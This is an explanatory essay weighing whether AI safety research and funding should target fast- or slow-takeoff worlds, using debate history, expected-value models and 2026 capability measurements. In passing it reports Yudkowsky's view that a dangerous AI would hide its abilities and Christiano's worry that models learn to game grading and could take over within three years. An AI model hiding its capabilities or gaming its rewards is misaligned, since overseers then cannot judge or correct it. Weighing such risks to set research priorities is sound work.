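# Whether AI Safety Effort Should Prioritize Fast-Takeoff or Slow-Takeoff Worlds

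## What do fast and slow takeoff mean, and why does the difference matter for safety work?

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI that far exceeds human ability in almost all areas. Forecasts of its length range from days to decades. The length matters for safety work because it determines how much people can still do once takeoff has begun. In a one-week takeoff, people would have only the safety methods they had on the first day. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for new research and new laws, and to make and fix some mistakes. Nobody knows how long takeoff will last, so the safety field (the people and funders whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI) has to decide without knowing whether the next researcher or dollar should go to preparing for a fast takeoff, a slow one, or something in between.

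### Duration, jumps and timelines

Arguments about takeoff tend to run together how long it lasts, whether it contains a sudden jump, and how soon it starts.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then researchers at Oxford, distinguished fast from slow takeoff by duration in a 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project. A fast takeoff lasts days, weeks or months, and a slow takeoff lasts years or decades. The boundary is somewhere around a year, and a takeoff that lasts from several months to a few years is called intermediate.

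A discontinuous takeoff is one with a sudden jump in capability. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous pace it delivers at once. For example, an advance equal to ten years of earlier progress is a ten-year discontinuity.

Takeoff can be fast without a sudden jump in capabilities. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

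Researchers disagree about how reassuring smooth progress is. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) argued about it at length online. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor. An hour before it went critical, it was almost critical, so progress was continuous in a sense, but at that point the reactor was useless as a source of power. Historians can nearly always find a precursor, but it may not have done anything that people would have noticed.

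Timelines are the time left until human-level AI arrives. In principle they are independent of takeoff speed. Human-level AI could come next year and then improve gradually for twenty years, or come in 2060 and far surpass people within a week. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats the two as separate axes and sets out the case for the combination in its title, which, according to the post, is the basis of OpenAI's strategy. In practice the two are harder to separate. Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster, gave two reasons in the 2026 Planned Obsolescence essay *Not all short timelines are created equal*. People who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect a longer wait for the first milestone. People who expect AGI within a year or two often mean something fairly mild by it, which makes the remaining distance to superintelligence, and so their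 takeoff, look longer. Two forecasters could agree on every event of the next decade and still report different takeoff speeds because they measure takeoff from different starting points.

### Yardsticks

Even people who agree on the milestones can disagree about which durations count as fast or slow. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord set their bands much closer together, so a five-year takeoff is slow by their definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

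In 2018 Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff that does not require a definition of human-level AI. As quoted in Alexander (2022), *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. World output now takes about 25 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. A slow takeoff would therefore include a period of very unusual growth before the economy reached the even faster growth of a one-year doubling.

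Cotra measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. She supposes that AI takes over all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft in 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years or so, those fields then make per calendar year. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop is slower because it has to run through chip plants, robots and the rest of the physical supply chain, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science will only speed research up modestly or keep it from slowing down.

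These yardsticks can give opposite verdicts on the same events. Suppose AI takes five years to go from human level to far beyond it, which is slow by the clock. Suppose also that the first human-level systems are expensive and firms adopt them cautiously, so that AI at first produces a thousandth as much as human workers do, and that its output then grows fivefold each year. With human output fixed at 100:

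| Years after human-level AI | AI output | World output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 102.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 162.5 |
| 5 | 312.5 | 412.5 |

World output grows by only 62% over the first four years, then more than doubles in the fifth. Adding ordinary growth of 3% a year in the human part of the economy would not bring the four-year increase to a doubling. This five-year takeoff is therefore fast by Christiano's test, which counts a takeoff as slow only if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

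In general, if AI output is *a* times human output and multiplies by *g* each year, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), or *a* = 1/(*g* − 2). If AI output triples every year, *a* is 1, meaning AI produces as much as all human workers. By then, AI's rise from almost nothing, plus ordinary growth, has already doubled the economy over the previous four years. So tripling is roughly the boundary, and faster growth fails the test for a slow takeoff. Christiano worked through the tripling case in a comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post that makes the same complaint about measuring takeoff by output. This calculation assumes that AI work replaces human work. Christiano expected the two to complement each other to some degree, which would slow takeoff by this measure, and he expected AI labor to concentrate in AI research, which would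 speed it up. He thought it fairly likely that some ways of valuing output would show a fast takeoff, and plausible that others would show a slow one.

For safety purposes, there is a case for defining takeoff speed by how much alignment work (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence, instead of by clock time or economic growth. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of a 2019 summer program, proposes this measure. If AI tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, a short takeoff might allow as much useful work as a long one does today. The measure is hard to use because, as a commenter on the post noted, nobody knows how much work would be enough, but it captures the right quantity, which clock time only approximates.

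### The dispute from 2008 to 2026

The argument took its modern form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts ("foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself explosively). Yudkowsky argued that evolution produced better animals and human brains produced better tools, but evolution and the brain themselves stayed almost the same. An AI that redesigns itself would also improve its ability to make further improvements. In his view, such an AI makes no progress below some threshold of ability, but above it each improvement makes the next one easier. Hanson, summarizing the view he opposed, wrote that a single computer might go from below human intelligence to world-conquering intelligence in a few days.

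Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. The team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, but it never displaced its rivals and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a small group with a head start should not expect to outpace everyone else. Yudkowsky could reply that Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people using them, and the example does not show what would happen if they had.

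Christiano defended the gradualist view in 2018 on different grounds. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already have transformed the economy. The word "slow" is confusing here, because on this view AI changes the world a great deal *before* superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a system with 95% of the technology often has far less than 95% of the effect. He expected growth to stay near its trend until the world abruptly ended, partly because regulators would keep early AI products off the market and partly because a dangerous AI would hide its abilities. The two disagreed less than the labels suggest, since Alexander reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

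By 2026 the argument had moved on to what happens after AI automates research. Cotra expects that within a year or two a large population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop things like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes that forecast as typical of the genre and calls for more careful thought about what building such things would require. This is close to Hanson's old doubt, but it concerns factories and materials rather than the community of tool builders.

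### How speed changes the job

The speed of takeoff determines how much warning people get. In a slow takeoff, the public and governments see powerful AI at work before it can cause the most serious harm. In a fast one, Alexander writes, the conventional wisdom will still be that transformative AI is thirty years away. Warning is only useful if people act on it, and Yudkowsky cited the slow official response to Covid as a reason to doubt they would.

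The amount of warning also affects who does the work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined that a slow takeoff would win AI safety the kind of support that work on climate change has, and with it perhaps hundreds of times the total amount of work done before. The new researchers would also know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable than earlier work done with less of that knowledge. Both figures were guesses, offered without data. If they are even roughly right, today's safety field would do most of the work in a fast takeoff but only a small part of it in a slow one.

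Takeoff speed also affects how well researchers can correct errors. In a fast takeoff, they have to finish their safety methods beforehand, without testing them on anything like the system they need to make safe. A slower takeoff lets them test weaker systems and fix what goes wrong. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* raises two doubts about this advantage. Lessons from an AI with twice human ability may not apply to a far more capable one, and when capabilities grow gradually, researchers may take each small step without reassessing the risk. A project that visibly threatened a sudden leap in capabilities might be easier to stop.

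Takeoff speed also affects how many actors have advanced AI. Cotra gives the example of a country six months ahead of its rivals. If takeoff is fast enough, that lead could give it weapons centuries ahead of theirs, and it could probably impose its will on everyone else. In a slow takeoff, competitors have time to catch up, and developers license copies of their systems to many customers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether having many actors is good overall, but they noted that it makes the world less dependent on any one system behaving well. It also means that nobody is in charge. Alexander concluded that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the less they should worry about getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should build the capacity to steer governments and companies.

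Preparing for a fast takeoff is partly different work from preparing for a slow one, so time and money spent on one are to some extent unavailable for the other. In an early discussion of which to prioritize, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended that safety research at the time generally focus on fast takeoffs, because far less work would get done in those worlds and each extra piece would count for more. They still thought slow takeoffs more likely to end well, and wanted people to push toward them where they could. They also warned, in a point that applies particularly to funders, that anyone choosing a broad strategy should not simply assume a fast takeoff, since the strategy may itself change how likely one is.

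Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* separates the probability of a scenario from the leverage of work within it, meaning how much added work improves the outcome if that scenario occurs. The paper is about timelines, but the same distinction applies to takeoff speed. An unlikely takeoff scenario could still be the best place for the next dollar, and a likely one could already have all the help it can use.

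## How can the value of safety work be compared across takeoff speeds?

To choose between a likely scenario and an unlikely one, a funder needs three quantities for each takeoff speed: how probable that world is, how much the work would raise the chance of a good outcome there, and how valuable a good outcome there would be. Multiplying the three for each world and adding up the results gives the expected value of the work:

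*value of a unit of work* = sum over worlds of (*probability of the world* × *gain in the chance of a good outcome* × *value of a good outcome*)

Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20% probability and a slow one 80%, and a good outcome is equally valuable in both. If a project raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points in the fast world and 0.01 in the slow one, it raises the overall chance of success by 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028 percentage points. About 70% of that gain comes from the fast world, even though it is less likely.

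Leverage is how much a project raises the chance of a good outcome, and danger only limits how large that gain can be. If a world ends badly 95% of the time, a project can raise the chance of a good outcome by at most 95 percentage points, and it may not raise it at all. The most likely world, the most dangerous world and the world of greatest leverage can therefore all be different. For example, a slow takeoff might be the most likely and go well with or without extra work, a very fast one might be the most dangerous and go badly either way, and extra work might matter most somewhere in between. Even the world of greatest leverage isn't always the best target, because it may be too unlikely to add much to the work's expected value.

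The value of a good outcome can also vary between worlds. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people overestimate the value of averting one catastrophe when they ignore background risk, the chance that a different catastrophe ruins the future anyway. Background risk doesn't affect the comparison if it lowers the value equally in every world. But if it accumulates at 1% a year, a good outcome loses about a tenth of its value over a ten-year takeoff and almost none over a one-week takeoff. Forethought's guesses of this value for different timelines vary by less than a factor of two. Differences in leverage can be far larger, so the examples below treat a good outcome as equally valuable in every world.

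### Logarithmic returns

Nobody can observe the leverage of work on an unsolved problem, so estimates of it come from models. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) sets out a simple one. People can estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but they don't know, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or write down a concrete description of human values. The model assumes that a problem of unknown difficulty is solved completely once total work reaches some threshold, and that any less work achieves nothing.

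If the threshold is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 20,000, then every doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. Let *x* be the least work that could plausibly solve the problem and *y* the most. After total work *R*, the chance of success is

*P* = ln(*R*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

The value of safety work grows with *k* times the logarithm of *R*, the total amount of work, where *k* = 1/ln(*y*/*x*). The slope of this curve, *k*/*R*, is the value of one more unit of work. If ten times as many people will work on a problem, each additional person adds a tenth as much.

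We can apply this to two worlds. Here, *R* means all the work anyone will do before the solution is needed, including during the takeoff.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Total work (researcher-years) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Value of one more researcher-year, with equal *k* | 0.2*k*/1,000 = 0.0002*k* | 0.8*k*/100,000 = 0.000008*k* |

The fast-takeoff world is a quarter as likely as the slow-takeoff world but gets a hundredth as much work, so added work aimed at it is worth 25 times as much. This hundredfold gap in work is, if anything, smaller than the one Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined.

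The result depends on *k* being equal in both worlds. If *k* in the fast world is one twenty-fifth of its value in the slow world, work for the two is equally valuable, and at one-fiftieth, work for the fast world is worth only half as much. Uncertainty about difficulty is unlikely to produce a gap that large. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) points out that widening the range of a problem's possible difficulty from three orders of magnitude to six only halves *k*. A twenty-fivefold gap needs some other explanation, such as a belief that most fast takeoffs would defeat any feasible preparation. If the chance of this is 96% for a fast takeoff and zero for a slow one, *k* in the fast world falls to one twenty-fifth. On these numbers, someone who neglects fast takeoffs for this reason has to put that chance at 96% or higher.

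Some work helps equally in both worlds. Its value is the sum of the two entries in the table, 0.000208*k*, 96% of which comes from the fast world. A planner who instead averaged the total work across the two worlds would get 80,200 researcher-years and a value of about 0.0000125*k*. This is nearly 17 times too low because the average obscures the scenario in which hardly anyone is working on the problem.

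### Where the logarithm may mislead

In another post, Cotton-Barratt argued that a field made up of many problems, as safety research is, should also show roughly logarithmic returns if the problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, the harder ones are not systematically more or less valuable, and no single discovery dwarfs the rest. The approximation can fail near the beginning and end of a field, which matters here because the comparison is between a young field in the fast-takeoff world and a mature one in the slow-takeoff world.

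Partial knowledge of the difficulty can also create exceptions to this pattern. If any solution includes 5,000 researcher-years of predictable, unavoidable labor, one more researcher-year achieves nothing in the fast world, which gets only 1,000. If a known but laborious method would take around 100,000 researcher-years, extra work in the slow world could be what completes it. Cotton-Barratt describes both kinds of exception, and in this example both favor work on the slow world.

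Returns may also diminish at a different rate. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy treats returns as logarithmic by default and cites Cotton-Barratt's model for it. Logarithmic returns are the η = 1 case of isoelastic returns, in which the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/*R*^η. If η is 0.5, a hundredfold difference in total work makes only a tenfold difference in the value of one more unit, and the fast world's advantage shrinks from a factor of 25 to 2.5. The advantage disappears when η is about 0.3.

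The size of the slow world's workforce is also uncertain, and using its average size exaggerates how crowded that world is. Cotton-Barratt noted that the calculation needs the average of 1/*R*, not the average of *R*. Suppose a slow takeoff is equally likely to attract 10,000 researcher-years or 190,000. The average is still 100,000, but the average of 1/*R* is the same as if the total were certain to be 19,000. The fast world's advantage therefore falls from 25 to less than 5. A real chance that the workforce will be much smaller than expected is a strong reason to keep working on slow takeoffs.

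### The logistic success curve

The chance of success cannot keep rising by the same amount with every doubling of work, because it cannot exceed 100%. The usual model is a logistic curve, an S-shape that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. It plots the chance of success, *P*, against the logarithm of the odds of success, and its slope is *P*(1 − *P*). The slope is 0.25 when *P* is 50% and about 0.01 when *P* is 1% or 99%. The same small increase in log-odds therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much in an evenly balanced world as in a nearly hopeless or nearly safe one.

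The phrase "logistic success curve" comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. In it, an investor hopes that some advice could raise a badly run drone company's chance of building a secure product from 0% to 10%. A security expert replies that good advice might multiply the odds by five, from one in a million to one in 200,000, which is still practically zero. A project that started with a 15% chance would be worth helping, because multiplying its odds by five would raise its chance to about 47%.

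The logistic curve seems to favor balanced worlds, while logarithmic returns favor neglected ones, but the two can be combined. If each doubling of total work multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, one more unit of work is worth *bP*(1 − *P*)/*R*, where *b* measures how strongly the odds respond to work. In effect, *k* now depends on how close the outcome is. With the same probabilities and workforces as before, and equal *b*, the comparison becomes:

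| Chance of success, fast | Chance of success, slow | Value of added work for the fast world, relative to the slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99% | about 630 times |
| 10% | 90% | 25 times |
| 10% | 50% | 9 times |
| 1% | 90% | 2.8 times |
| 1% | 50% | equal |
| 0.1% | 50% | one-tenth |

A low chance of success does not by itself rule out prioritizing the fast world. If that chance is 1%, safety work there is still as valuable as in a slow world where success and failure are equally likely, because the fast world's smaller workforce makes up for its flatter curve and lower probability. At 0.1%, work on the fast world is much less valuable.

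A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's post asked whether their case for fast takeoffs depended on this sort of curve. According to the reply, it called for only a modest adjustment, since no argument about the problem's difficulty was robust enough to justify a narrow estimate. The reply also noted that if the horizontal axis is a log scale, extra work probably does the most good to the left of the middle. The combined formula gives the same result. If doubling the work quadruples the odds of success, an added researcher-year helps most when the chance of success is 25%. If doubling the work only doubles the odds, an added researcher-year helps most when almost no work has been done, and helps less as work accumulates.

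### Formal models of timing

Most formal work on this subject is about timelines, and only some of it applies to takeoff speed. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when different kinds of work do the most good. People can see the problem more clearly if they wait. Ord thought research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, because it might address the wrong danger or duplicate what others would do anyway. Correcting the field's direction, improving skills and recruiting people all do more good the earlier they happen, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Research that has to be done in sequence also needs an early start.

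Ord recommended more of this groundwork for a decade and more direct research afterwards. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and that decade has now passed. The same reasoning supports leaving some of the research for a slow takeoff until human-level AI exists, and starting long chains of research for a fast takeoff now. Ord later added, crediting Cotton-Barratt, that early direct research is a hedge against the risk arriving before many people have worked on it.

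Cotton-Barratt turned that hedge into a calculation. His two scenarios are AI that arrives within 20 years and AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated how the scenarios compare:

| Ratio | Range of estimates | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work done now, soon to later | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
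| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Cotton-Barratt's first model assumes that work today does not affect how much others do. Multiplying the first three medians gives 3.3, so work aimed at early AI is about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI. The second model assumes that work today leads to more work later. Raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher permanently, and with logarithmic returns that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. Only the probabilities and the work done so far matter in this model, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at later AI is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and tentatively concluded that early AI deserved more attention.

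The estimates behind the medians vary widely. Using the lowest estimate of each ratio in the first model gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. This range is wider than one would expect from Cotton-Barratt's conclusion that neither scenario has an advantage of several orders of magnitude, although no one person necessarily gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates.

The first model seems to fit takeoff speed better. The large workforce expected in a slow takeoff would mostly arrive even if today's researchers recruited no one, because powerful AI would itself make people worry about safety. The second model still applies to the extent that today's small field determines what the newcomers work on.

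*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more elaborate model, in which a single funder spends money on research and on influence over AI developers. Research and influence together produce a level of preparedness, and the chance of success is a logistic function of that level. For each date, the model multiplies the chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives then. It adds up the results, with a discount for later dates, and searches for the spending plan with the highest total. Under most assumptions, the best plan spent 5% to 35% of the funder's capital each year, compared with an actual rate of at most about 3%.

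Their results also show how an S-curve and diminishing returns can coexist. With $4 million, the model's score, a discounted chance of success, was 0.03. It rose to 0.04 with $40 million, 0.09 with $400 million, 0.32 with $4 billion and 0.67 with $40 billion. Each tenfold increase in funding raised the score by more than the one before, as on the lower half of an S-curve. Yet the gain per extra $100 million fell at every step, from about 3.4 percentage points to about 0.1. In this model, a field with little funding gains more from each extra dollar than a well-funded one, even though it is much more likely to fail.

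Takeoff speed enters the model only through an optional "fire alarm", a period in which funders know that AGI is close and can spend quickly. Cook and Corlouer suggest that people who expect a slow takeoff should use this option and assume high returns to research during the alarm. A six-month alarm in which funders could spend a tenth of their money raised the score by 36%, and a one-year alarm with a fifth of the money raised it by 56%. The alarm also made it optimal to spend more beforehand, which counts against saving up for a slow takeoff. But the model has no good way to represent research funded by others, which its authors consider its biggest weakness. This is a serious gap when comparing takeoff speeds, because the two worlds differ mainly in how much others will do.

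### Known inputs and guesses

The amount of past work is the least uncertain input, but estimating it still takes some guessing. Cook and Corlouer started with $243.5 million in Open Philanthropy grants, assumed this was two-thirds of all spending, and arrived at $365 million. The probability of each takeoff speed, the amount of future work in each world, the chance of success and the rate of diminishing returns are all judgments. Cook estimated the model's roughly 40 inputs and reported thinking about each for at least five minutes, and about some for only that long.

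These guesses are too rough to give a precise ratio, but they can show how wrong an input would have to be to change the decision. In the two-world example, with logarithmic returns and equal *k*, work on the slow world becomes the better choice only if the probability of a fast takeoff is below about 1%, or if a slow takeoff would attract fewer than 4,000 researcher-years instead of the assumed 100,000. The second condition depends on how companies and governments will behave, so people who agree about how fast AI will improve could still disagree about it.

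## How likely is a fast takeoff on the evidence of 2026?

Few people who have modeled takeoff put the probability of a fast one below 1%, the break-even point in the two-world example. Under less favorable assumptions about returns and workforce, though, it matters a lot whether that probability is 10% or 50%.

### The feedback loop

Most of that probability comes from AI automating AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI. Once AI does this work, a better algorithm lets a company run more or smarter AI researchers on the chips it already has, and those researchers look for the next improvement. Nobody has to build anything physical, so the loop could in principle run in months. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

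Against this, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains the parameter that many models use to compare the two effects:

*r* = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

If *r* is 1, doubling the research effort eventually doubles efficiency. After full automation, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so efficiency keeps doubling at a steady pace. The doublings speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

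A simple version shows how much depends on *r*. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, and ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Time to a thousandfold gain |
| --- | --- |
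| 0.4 | about 1,500 years |
| 0.9 | 14 months |
| 1.0 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 2.5 months |

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives low, central and high estimates for *r* of 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6. That range covers nearly every position in the dispute. Near the middle of the range, though, whether *r* is above or below 1 matters less than the word "explosion" suggests, because an *r* of 0.9 still produces a thousandfold gain in little more than a year.

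Past data can also make *r* look too high. Many algorithms help large models more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one design is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Companies have been adding computing power while they improve their algorithms, so some of the apparent algorithmic progress depends on that extra power, which would hardly grow during a software explosion. Davidson thinks the distortion is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months. But in his year-long worked example, the correction lowers the efficiency gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. That is a cut of about a quarter on a log scale, enough to lower *r* from 1.2 to 0.9. More frequent measurement would shrink the correction, but the central estimate is close enough to 1 that even a modest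 correction matters. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to settle the question.

### Computing power, experiments and data

The table includes labor as the only input to research. But AI researchers spend much of their effort on experiments, which need computing power. If a hundred times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would get a hundredth of the computing power. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If a project spends half its time waiting for training runs that can't be sped up, infinitely fast researchers would only double its pace.

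The main way around this is to choose better experiments. *TastyBench*, a project to measure "research taste" in language models, describes taste as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips.

There is some indirect evidence on how tight these limits are. According to *Notes*, a page of informal research by the AI evaluation organization METR, the AI developer Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers get done. For instance, if 1% more code adds 0.5% to research output, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. If research instead needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and other work took up half of researchers' time, even instant coding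 could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise seems to rule that out, unless much of the extra code is worth little. One objection is roughly that teams now try many more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa.

Chip production expands slowly because new plants take years to build, so a takeoff that finishes within months has to run mostly on existing hardware. If software gains stall before it finishes, further progress depends on new plants, and the takeoff becomes intermediate or slow.

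Data may be another limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public training recipes and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If developers run short of good text and synthetic data turns out to be a poor substitute, they would lose the larger source of these gains. Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect this, and they note that data quality may matter less for large models. They also report a reply from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that much past progress on data came from simply testing one dataset against another, which automated researchers could do well.

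### Forecasts

Alexander reported in 2022 that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at one in three. That estimate used the test based on world output, so it is not directly comparable with later forecasts. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that the year after full automation of AI R&D would bring several orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, released a model in which AI automates coding, then automates research judgment, then improves itself to superintelligence. The last stage is fast if AI's research taste improves quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Kwa's simplified version from February 2026, which has eight parameters, predicts 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032, but it doesn't predict how fast AI would progress after that.

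Forethought's 2025 paper gives the estimates closest to the probability a funder needs. It gives about a 60% chance that software improvements would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten years' worth in that time.

Christiano has since made a much more alarming forecast. Forbes Australia (November 2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that he told an audience in Toronto he saw a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His forecast is about danger and timing rather than takeoff speed, since a takeover within three years could follow a fast takeoff or happen partway through a slower one that had already begun.

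### What the 2026 measurements show

The most striking new data concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual score, called loss or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's scores and argued that they are key to understanding the pace of AI. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the models gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and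 47%, respectively, on geometric average.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. He also thinks a rapid succession of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

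Loss does not capture much of the recent progress in AI, so this does not mean that progress sped up sevenfold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although they came out almost three years apart. AI improved enormously in between, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss does not reflect. Anthropic's chief science officer makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

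The data also don't show what caused the drop. OpenAI's chart leaves out how much computing power went into each model, as Raschka notes, so we can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs. Only the effect of better algorithms is evidence about *r*. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. The blog calls this doubtful but acknowledges that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

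The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the slope since February. Loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a model at 0.76 in about September 2026, which is twice the old rate. A burst like this still matters for safety, because the earlier trend would have given people outside the company little warning.

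Broader measures of capability also suggest that progress has become about twice as fast. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four capability metrics around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, while the fourth showed no change. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, according to a November 2026 report by the Chinese news site Huxiu, which adds that other explanations remain open. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist offers one such explanation, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about two times, and that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year or so later. In that case, AI assistance with research need not have contributed much.

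METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it studied this question, but outsiders cannot settle the question from its published findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct test of the experiment bottleneck. It tested AI models on eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence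 interval 1.15 to 4.37). This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

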